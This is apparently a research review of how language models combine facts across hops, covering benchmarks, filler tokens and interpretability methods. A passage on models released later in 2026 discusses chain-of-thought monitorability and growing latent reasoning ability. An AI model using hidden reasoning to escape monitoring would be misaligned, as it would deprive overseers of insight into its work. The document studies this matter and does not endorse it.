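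Thinking seemed to keep distractor documents from lowering accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, when it wrote out its reasoning, did as well with 18 documents as with only the two it needed. However, they tested no other thinking model, and their appendix describes a drop on MuSiQue. Telling the model which documents it needed still raised its MuSiQue accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, so it must have been missing some of them. On NeoQA, thinking took about six times as many output tokens.

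### Omanic and the fourth hop

A wrong final answer doesn't reveal which hop failed. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, therefore made 967 four-hop test questions with an answer recorded for every step. They extended two-hop MuSiQue questions with facts from Wikidata, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the new steps, and had trained students check the results. At least one step in each question involves mathematics. One question breaks down as follows:

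1. Who is the author of *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What is his country of citizenship? Ireland.
3. How many different three-member committees can seven candidates form? 35.
4. Which Irish political party was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

The models received no documents, so Omanic tests recall and calculation as well as the ability to combine facts. The table gives the percentage of four-option multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly. When the models answered each step separately, they received the correct answers to any earlier steps they needed.

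| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |

The fourth step was the hardest for both models, even with correct inputs. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining several facts, but the last question is often harder in itself. In the example, it requires knowing when a party was founded and doing a subtraction, while step 1 requires only knowing who wrote a well-known play.

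Gu and colleagues also measured how errors spread by making the models use their own earlier answers. When the models answered directly, their average error rate at step 4 was 33.0%, compared with 28.3% when the earlier answers were correct. Inherited mistakes therefore added 4.7 percentage points, and most of the errors at step 4 would have occurred anyway. Writing out the reasoning lowered the error rate at every step, but errors still spread.

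A chain of thought helped models most when they already knew the facts and only had to combine them. On questions where models could answer all four parts separately, they got only about 60% right without a chain of thought, and using one added 21.9 points. When they got three of the parts wrong, it made no difference.

### Both parts right and the whole wrong

Meng and colleagues looked for the same failure in reading tasks. They translated questions and documents from HotpotQA and MuSiQue into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They gave the models only the documents needed to answer each question, sometimes in different languages. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document might identify her as Shirley Temple, and a French one might describe Temple as chief of protocol.

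The language of the document containing the answer mattered more than the language of the one containing the bridge entity. On English questions, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored an F1 of 56.1 when both documents were in English, 55.5 when only the document with the bridge entity was translated, and 48.6 when only the document with the answer was translated.

The researchers then asked Gemma each part separately. It answered both parts correctly for up to 18% of the two-hop questions it had gotten wrong. The highest figure comes from tests entirely in Chinese. When the languages were mixed, the share was between 5% and 11%. Failing to combine known parts is therefore not specific to working across languages.

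Telling Gemma to think step by step fixed only some of these failures. The researchers had more success when they gave the model the two smaller questions, let it answer them in order, and then repeated the original question along with the model's answers. This raised the average F1 on the failed questions from 7 to 40, so much of the difficulty lay in breaking the question down. It is odd that the score didn't rise further, since the answer to the second smaller question is also the answer to the original one, and the model only had to repeat it.

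### Right answers with a wrong part

A system can also answer a multi-hop question correctly while getting one of the steps wrong. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into sub-questions. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. A system correctly answered 1999 but, when asked for the film, named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by matching the words "Guns N' Roses".

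In three leading systems of the time, 49.8% to 60.4% of correct answers came with at least one wrong part. A more lenient comparison of wording lowered the range to about 38% to 49%.

Skipped hops can't explain all of these cases. Sometimes a system answered the whole question correctly but got the second part wrong, even though that part has the same answer and names the film. The systems may have handled the unfamiliar wording of the shorter questions poorly, so the figures probably overstate how often they took shortcuts.

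Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma, although they had removed the questions that their models could answer without both documents. When languages were mixed, Gemma failed to identify the bridge entity in 12% of its correct answers to English questions and 33% of those to Chinese questions. Yet when the researchers erased parts of the documents to see which words affected the answer, the document with the bridge entity accounted for at least a third of the effect. Gemma was therefore using that document even though it couldn't name the bridge entity when asked. In some cases, it may have identified the person but written the name differently from the reference answer, which is easy to do when translating an English name into Chinese.

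## Answering two-hop questions without written steps

To answer a two-hop question without documents in its prompt or written reasoning, a model has to recall both facts and combine them before it writes the first word of its answer. It can't look the facts up, or write down the bridge entity and read it back. Models from 2024 did this latent composition reliably for only a few kinds of question. In a January 2026 test, the best model correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions this way.

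### The compositionality gap

The *compositionality gap* measures how often a model fails to combine facts it knows. It is the percentage of multi-hop questions the model gets wrong among those whose single-hop parts it answers correctly. The table shows invented results for a model that was asked 100 two-hop questions and, separately, each of their parts.

| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong | Total |
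|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| At least one part wrong | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model answered both parts correctly for 75 questions but got the full question wrong for 30 of them, so its compositionality gap is 30 ÷ 75 = 40%. It also got five full questions right despite getting one of the parts wrong, presumably by guessing or taking a shortcut.

Researchers divide the number of failures by different totals. Dividing the 30 failures by all 100 questions gives 30%, while dividing them by the 50 questions the model got wrong gives 60%. Meng and colleagues used the second method to get their figure of up to 18% for Gemma. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the rate as a share of all examples, but its charts divide by the examples whose hops the model solved.

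The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a weaker model knows both parts of only 20 questions and gets 12 of those wrong. Its gap is 60%, which is worse than the stronger model's 40%. But as a share of all 100 questions, its failures are 12%, compared with 30% for the stronger model, so it looks better because it knows less.

### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in their 2022 paper *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 questions in 17 categories. Answering each question requires identifying a country or year linked to a famous person, then recalling a fact about it, such as the country's capital or that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature.

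Models that correctly answered both single-fact questions still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. This gap didn't shrink in larger models, because they improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them. Writing out the steps narrowed it. In a method called self-ask, the model wrote follow-up questions to itself and answered them before giving its final answer.

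Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement with newer models on 18 tasks, which included arithmetic, translation and facts. Depending on the task, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the examples whose hops it could solve. They also compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
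| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (reasoning model) | 49% → 18% |

Here the gap shrank as models grew, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. Llama 3 did not improve between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model.

The reasoning models still had a gap, which is surprising because they could write down the intermediate result. The scoring may explain part of this gap. One of the four tasks asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, and only one answer counts as correct. For "bogus", the expected antonym is "authentic" and the expected translation is "auténtico". A model that uses "genuine" instead is marked wrong, even though it combined the two steps correctly.

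### The Scarlett Johansson problem

A low gap is encouraging only if the model combined the facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year.

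A model can reach the same answer without using the year, and so without using both facts. Many texts mention Johansson together with the United States, so the model may produce the answer from her name alone. The wording may also be enough, because "United States" often follows "the country of".

Compositional Celebrities was highly vulnerable to the first kind of shortcut. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents that mention both the person in a question and its answer. They found at least one for 85% of the questions overall, 100% of those about capitals, and only 21% of those asking for a country's name in Urdu. A shared document doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, but it means the 40% gap probably understates how often GPT-3 failed to combine facts.

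Yang and colleagues built a stricter set, SOCRATES, in several steps:

1. They paired facts from Wikidata that are well known separately but that people rarely mention together. They left out pairs with an obvious link, such as the University of Washington and the United States.
2. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections and removed every question whose first and last entities appeared in the same document under any of their names. This and the earlier selection left 7,232 questions.
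3. They asked each model the question again with key information missing, for example with "the person" in place of Scarlett Johansson's name. If the model got the full question right and could also answer the incomplete one, they excluded the question for that model.
4. They excluded correct answers in which the model had written down the bridge entity, such as "1984, United States", or had listed several candidates.

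Their score, *latent composability*, is the percentage of correct answers among the remaining questions whose parts the model knows, so it is the opposite of the compositionality gap. The last two steps remove only correct answers, so they may discard some real successes along with the lucky guesses.

Scores were about three times higher on average on a comparison set that had almost the same mix of questions but lacked these protections against shortcuts.

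### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The best two showed an enormous difference between types of bridge entity.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

A typical country question names a university and asks for its country's national anthem. A typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born. The results include only cases in which the model could answer both parts correctly on their own.

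The overall scores mostly reflect the year questions, which make up 96% of the set because the document search removed far more questions of the other types. A single figure for latent composition therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of questions. GPT-4o's gap is 49% on Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks and about 92% on SOCRATES.

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the SOCRATES questions whose parts it knew, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference than it did without one. Larger models were only slightly better than smaller ones at answering without written steps, but much better when they wrote the steps out.

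The training data of most models is secret, so the high scores on country questions could still come from a shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the search for shared documents using Google, and the strong results remained. They also examined OLMo 7B, a small open model whose entire training text they could search. Among 110 suitable questions whose entities had never appeared together in that text, the model answered 13 correctly at some point. The rate is low, but the correct answers show that latent composition can develop in ordinary training.

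Researchers suspect that countries work better because models often see facts about them together or already combined during training. Fine-tuning models on invented facts lets experimenters control what the models have seen, but models successfully combine such facts much less often.

### Chaining facts through numbers

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results on a new set of questions, including the one about radon and Tesla's age at death. Nearly all of them use a number as the bridge, much like the year questions that 2024 models failed.

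Each chain usually starts with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. A template then turns the number into another question. For example, 41 can lead to the element with atomic number 41, the 41st state to join the United States, or the winner of an Oscar for a film released in 1941. Further templates go from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from an award winner to a date of birth. One three-hop question works like this:

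1. What is the atomic number of lanthanum? 57.
2. Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1900 + 57? Albert Camus.
3. On what day of the month was he born? The 7th.

The model receives all this as one question and has to reply "7" immediately. Any other text before the answer, including "57" or "Camus", makes the response wrong.

Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that a model always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The same holds for the intermediate results. To prevent shortcuts, he linked unrelated subjects rather than searching training texts. He also avoided descriptions that are almost names. For instance, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that a model may hardly need a hop to get from one to the other. The same could be true of a famous university and its country, which might help explain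 the high scores on Yang and colleagues' country questions.

Missing knowledge can explain few of the failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Almost all of its wrong answers without written steps therefore count toward the compositionality gap.

The table gives each model's result with the prompt that suited it best.

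| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models weren't always better, since Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores fit a constant failure rate per join between facts up to three hops. If it joins one fact to the next 60% of the time, it should answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, close to the actual 34%. But it should then answer about 22% of four-hop questions, far more than it did. The network may run out of layers before finishing the fourth hop. The four-hop questions also depend heavily on birthdays and numbers of counties, which models may recall less easily than the names of elements.

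The choice of facts affects the scores. When Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He suspects, without much confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with *filler tokens*, meaningless text between the question and the answer. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions, so filler almost doubled its three-hop score. Filler raised Opus 4's score from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions, but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop ones.

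Filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300, add no information, but the network processes each one and so gains another position where it can retrieve facts and store results. It can use all of these positions when it produces the answer. Unlike a chain of thought, filler is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer.

Repeating the question helps in a similar way. A language model can't use later words while processing earlier ones, but if the question appears twice, the model can use the whole first copy while processing the second.

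Filler tokens didn't help older models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 scored the same with filler as without it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, was the first model to benefit measurably. The table gives scores on generated arithmetic problems, each with six to eight whole numbers.

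| Model | Question once | Question ten times | Counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

Repetition was generally more reliable than filler, especially for weaker models. Too much filler could lower scores, and Opus 4.5's fell to 55.5% when the count went to 1,000.

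On a set of 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. The content of the filler hardly mattered, since rows of dots and Latin placeholder text gave almost the same result as counting. Greenblatt also estimated how long the problems would take a strong high-school student, and found that repeating the question let capable models solve problems that would take the student about 1.3 times as long.

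Greenblatt tested whether the filler merely changes how the model interprets the prompt, perhaps by signalling that accuracy matters. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the original wording, 50.4% without the sentence that explained the filler, and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens" instead.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Reading Between the Dots* that models compute something during the filler. They used open models, which let them examine the networks' internal values. DeepSeek V3 improved with filler on all four of their tasks. One two-hop task asks for the last letter of a place name that the model has to find first, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70%. Filler made no difference when it came before the question, because the model had nothing yet to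 work on.

In another task, the model must recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. Brauer and colleagues translated the model's internal values at each filler token into the numbers they most resembled. They usually found the first number in the early filler tokens, the second number later, and the sum just before the answer.

They then ran a simpler task, adding a given number to one recalled fact, and copied the internal values at the filler tokens from one question into another. In 13% of cases, the model gave the first question's answer, so the answer depends on what the model stores at those tokens.

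When the model got the sum of two facts wrong, both facts were still present in the filler, which shows that many of these errors came from combining the facts rather than from failing to recall them. The correct sum was absent, as expected when the model gave a different answer.

### Doubts about the Gemini scores

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest scores on Greenblatt's questions, but they are also the least certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by showing the model 20 examples of immediate answers and writing the beginning of its reply. He counted a reply as wrong if it included any reasoning.

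Greenblatt accessed Gemini through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Gemini might sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text, which would make its scores too high. Greenblatt puts the chance of a large error from this at slightly under 10%. He limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning, and removing the limit barely changed the results. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions also suggests that it wasn't using hidden reasoning, since written steps would have made those questions easy.

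The unusual set-up could also have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's scores. On the arithmetic problems, counting to 100 reduced its accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the question raised it to 68.3%. With some prompts, Gemini reasoned much more often despite the examples, and those replies counted as failures.

### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

Greenblatt also had models add recalled numbers to test whether they struggle with recalling several facts or with using one fact to find the next. In a question such as "What is the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died?", neither fact depends on the other, so a model can look up 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them.

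Models did better at adding a given number of facts than at answering questions with the same number of hops. Gemini 3 Pro added two facts correctly 89.0% of the time, and Opus 4.5 did so 85.7% of the time. Many wrong answers were close to the correct total. With six facts to add, 75% of Gemini's answers were within ten of it, although a typical total was nearly 300.

Accuracy fell sharply when the models also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Gemini 3 Pro got 36.0% of these questions right and Opus 4.5 only 7.3%. The two sets of questions didn't use exactly the same facts, but these models know the elements' atomic numbers very well. They could recall and add the facts, but often couldn't use the sum to look up another fact.

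In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and set the uranium question as a test for 2026. In these tests, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. His harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 got it wrong every time.

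### Lookup tables in the prompt

In his last test, Greenblatt removed the need to recall facts by giving Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible input and its answer, such as the physics Nobel laureate for each year. The model still had to answer immediately, but it could look up each hop in the prompt.

When the prompt repeated the question and tables several times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. When answering from memory, it had done worse than Opus 4, which scored 31% on two-hop questions and 7% on three-hop questions.

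Opus 4.5 can therefore follow at least three dependent steps without writing anything down, and it has learned almost all the facts that the ordinary questions require. Its difficulty with those questions is in recalling a fact from memory when the cue is a result it has only just worked out.

The comparison doesn't prove that recall is the only obstacle. Attention is very good at finding a matching entry in the prompt, and this may take fewer layers than retrieving a fact from memory. The network might also link the tables while reading them, before it identifies where the chain starts. The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs found paths in roughly this way, by joining short connections into longer ones across the whole graph at once. A model can't link facts in advance like this when they aren't in the prompt.

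### Models released later in 2026

Kimi K2.5, an open reasoning model, also benefits from filler. Brauer and colleagues found that, with the model's written reasoning turned off, filler raised its accuracy on sums of two facts from 39% to 48%. When told to produce its own filler by writing dots or counting instead of reasoning in words, the model complied in 71% of attempts, and it then solved more systems of equations than when it answered immediately.

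Evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 comes mainly from mathematics. OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without written steps as pretraining improves their text prediction, and that some architectural changes also help. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the model solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

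Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal values through the same layers more than once. Such a network can take more steps that each depend on the last before it writes a token, so January's near-chance scores on four-hop questions may not hold for Astra.

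## Where inside the network the second hop fails

When a model knows both facts but answers a two-hop question wrongly, researchers can't tell from the answer alone which hop failed, so they examine the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the network holds for each token after each layer. In many failures, the bridge entity is present in these states, and the error occurs later in the computation. Researchers disagree about how the network gets from the bridge entity to the answer, and whether it always needs a bridge entity.

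### Reading a state and replacing a state

The *logit lens* interprets a hidden state from a lower layer by applying the conversion that turns the network's last state into next-token scores. If "Stevie" scores highly at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", the state there probably contains information about Stevie Wonder.

The logit lens shows one token at a time and relies on lower layers storing information in the same format as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The lens may therefore miss a word that is present in another format. It may also show a word that plays no part in the answer.

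*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a more flexible way to read hidden states. The researcher writes a second prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, then replaces the placeholder's hidden state with one copied from the original run. The model continues the pattern by describing whatever the copied state encodes. This can reveal a whole name, often from lower layers than the logit lens can. But the copied state passes through further layers in the second run, and these could complete a lookup that the original run never made.

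*Activation patching* tests whether a state affects the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some internal values in one run with values saved from another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher copies one state from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information is elsewhere, or the network holds a second copy of it.

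Even a successful patch doesn't show what the state contained. It might have held the identity of the tower, which later layers used to look up the city, or it might already have held "Paris". In a two-hop question, the state could likewise hold either the bridge entity or the final answer.

### The two-stage account

According to the standard account, a model completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" as follows:

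1. In the early layers, at the end of the song title, the network combines "the singer of" with the title and recalls Stevie Wonder.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about him to the last word, "is", where the network produces its answer.
3. In the later layers, at "is", the network looks up his mother and recalls Lula.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) estimated how much each layer of GPT-2 Large contributed to answering 100 two-hop questions. The contributions clustered in layers 0–10, 17–22 and 29–35. This pattern resembles the three steps, but the estimates don't show which entity each layer represents.

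In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They approximated the network with a more interpretable one whose parts often respond to a single concept. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the parts for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". They then suppressed the representation of Texas and activated that of California in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento". The later layers must have used the state to find the capital.

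A direct link from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time as the two-step route. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. The example shows that the two-step route exists in this model, but not how often the model uses it.

### The first hop improves with size

Yang and colleagues, whose study supplied the "Superstition" question, tested the hops separately in three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

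The first-hop test compared each prompt with altered versions that no longer pointed to the bridge entity. For "the singer of 'Superstition'", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, one version changed the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") and another changed the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). The test measured how often the logit lens gave "Stevie" a higher score for the original prompt than for the altered one. Changing the relation is the stricter comparison because it keeps the song title, which alone might raise the score for "Stevie".

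To test the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raised this score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 50% in every row of the table, and each figure comes from the layer with the highest result.

| Test | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
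| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but were no more reliable at using it. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink with size in GPT-3. The gap did shrink with size in the later Llama 3 family, so the pattern may not hold for newer models.

The tests record only the direction of a change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. The 61% therefore doesn't mean that the 70B model completes the second hop for 61% of prompts. Success on one hop's test also seems to have been almost unrelated to success on the other's. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded for at most 46% of prompts when the song was changed, close to the roughly 45% (0.71 × 0.64) expected if they were independent.

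The second-hop test's success rate also varied widely by type of question. It was above 80% at all three model sizes for prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem. The bridge entity in these prompts is a country, and models also did best with countries as bridge entities in the SOCRATES test by Yang and colleagues.

### Hopping too late

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a fact stored in layer 8 isn't automatically available in layer 20. If the network identifies Stevie Wonder only in layer 12, the computation has already passed the layer that could have supplied his mother's name. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that many two-hop failures happen this way.

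"Hopping Too Late" (Biran et al., 2024) uses 82,020 two-hop questions, such as one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To limit shortcuts, the paper excludes questions that a model could still answer when the first entity (here, the song) or the first relation (here, "performer") was removed. It then compares correct answers with failures in which the model answered each hop correctly on its own.

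The Patchscopes method revealed the bridge entity at the end of the song title in 46% to 75% of correct answers, depending on the model, and in 41% to 78% of failures. The difference was larger for the final answer, which could be read at the last word in 71% to 86% of correct answers but only 33% to 65% of failures. There were also signs that information passed from the title to the last word, mostly in the middle layers. For example, blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time could change the model's output.

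"Hopping Too Late" introduced *back-patching* to test the timing explanation. The method saves a state from a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and lets the network continue from there. A state that represents John Lennon then passes through the layers that store facts about him.

The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable at the title, and the share of failures that back-patching repaired.

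| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, correct answers | Bridge readable, failures | Repaired at the title | Repaired at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

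A failure counts as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck, and choosing the pair that works requires already knowing the answer. But luck can't easily explain why, in the Llama 2 13B results, inserting a state low in the network often helped, while inserting it near the top almost never did.

Back-patching also gives the network extra layers, which could help for other reasons, so the repairs don't prove that the later layers lacked the fact. The direct evidence on timing is even weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, by three layers at most, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

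Some failures must happen after the bridge entity appears, and perhaps after the second hop. In a third to two thirds of failures, the correct answer was readable at the last word, yet the model wrote something else. Pan and colleagues describe another study in which the signal for the bridge entity was so strong in the upper layers that it outweighed the signal for the answer. The model would then answer "Stevie Wonder" instead of "Lula" even though the network had found both. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained from scratch and traced failures to upper layers that had not learned to reason from a bridge entity.

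### Answers that become readable first

If the network works through the hops in order, the bridge entity should appear before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many cases in which it didn't. They used the same Patchscopes set-up to test GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. The table covers questions that Llama 3 answered correctly and whose parts it also answered correctly. The last column includes only questions for which both entities became readable.

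| Hops | First bridge entity readable (average layer) | Final answer readable at the last word (average layer) | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

In Liu and colleagues' two-hop questions, the answer appeared before the bridge entity in 37% of individual cases, so their statement that two-hop questions show no inversion is true only of the averages. With four hops, the order at the last word was completely reversed in both models, with the final answer appearing first and the first bridge entity last. Biran and colleagues' data hint at the same pattern. At the last word, the answer became readable earlier, on average, than the bridge entity in three of their six models.

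To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose a *recall-and-extract* account. The early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, at several positions in the question, including facts that belong to later hops. Attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer from this material. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the routes that could produce it:

P(answer) = Σ P(route) × P(answer | route).

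A model can reach the answer hop by hop or recall it directly from the words of the question. Liu and colleagues compare the direct route to intuition. They think the two-stage account is right about the most common route but wrong that it is the only one.

One explanation is that the failures come from two weaknesses. Sometimes the early layers recall too little about the later hops, even though the model can recall the same facts when asked about them separately. Other times the answer is present, but attention doesn't strengthen it enough to outweigh competing answers. On this account, back-patching helps because it adds information from deep layers to the early recall, and a chain of thought helps because each written name gives the network more context for recalling the next fact.

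The evidence for inversion is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Early layers give noisy readings, and Liu and colleagues warn that the tool can produce common names, such as countries, by coincidence. When they repeated the analysis without the 90% of readings least similar to the question, the average inversion for four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. The bridge entity in two-hop questions appeared around layer 4.6 in their tests and around layer 8.9 in those by Biran and colleagues, who used the same model and tool but different questions. Because changing the questions can shift the result by about four layers, differences of a layer or less are hard to interpret.

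An early answer could also come from a shortcut. Liu and colleagues required the model to know every part of a question, but that doesn't rule out a shortcut.

They tested whether the early recall affects the output by adding noise to the starting entity, saving the resulting states, and inserting them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few words lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing the starting entity did. In Llama 3, the effect at the last words was much weaker. But on average, GPT-J showed no inversion between the first bridge entity and the final answer at any number of hops. The early recall therefore had the most influence in the model where the order was least unusual, so the inversion is a poor sign of when early recall affects the output.

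### Answers with no readable bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick asked whether the bridge entity appears at all. They mainly studied Llama 3 3B, on questions where it answered both hops and the full question correctly. Each prompt gave ten input-output pairs, such as films and their directors' birth years, without naming the relation, so the wording didn't suggest an intermediate step.

When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the logit lens clearly showed the English antonym before the Spanish word. In the film task, the lens never clearly showed the director, although the model gave the right year. Adding 10 to a number and doubling it left a different trace from adding 100 and doubling it, so the form of the task doesn't determine the method the model uses. In 82% of individual examples, the trace of an intermediate result was either strong or almost absent.

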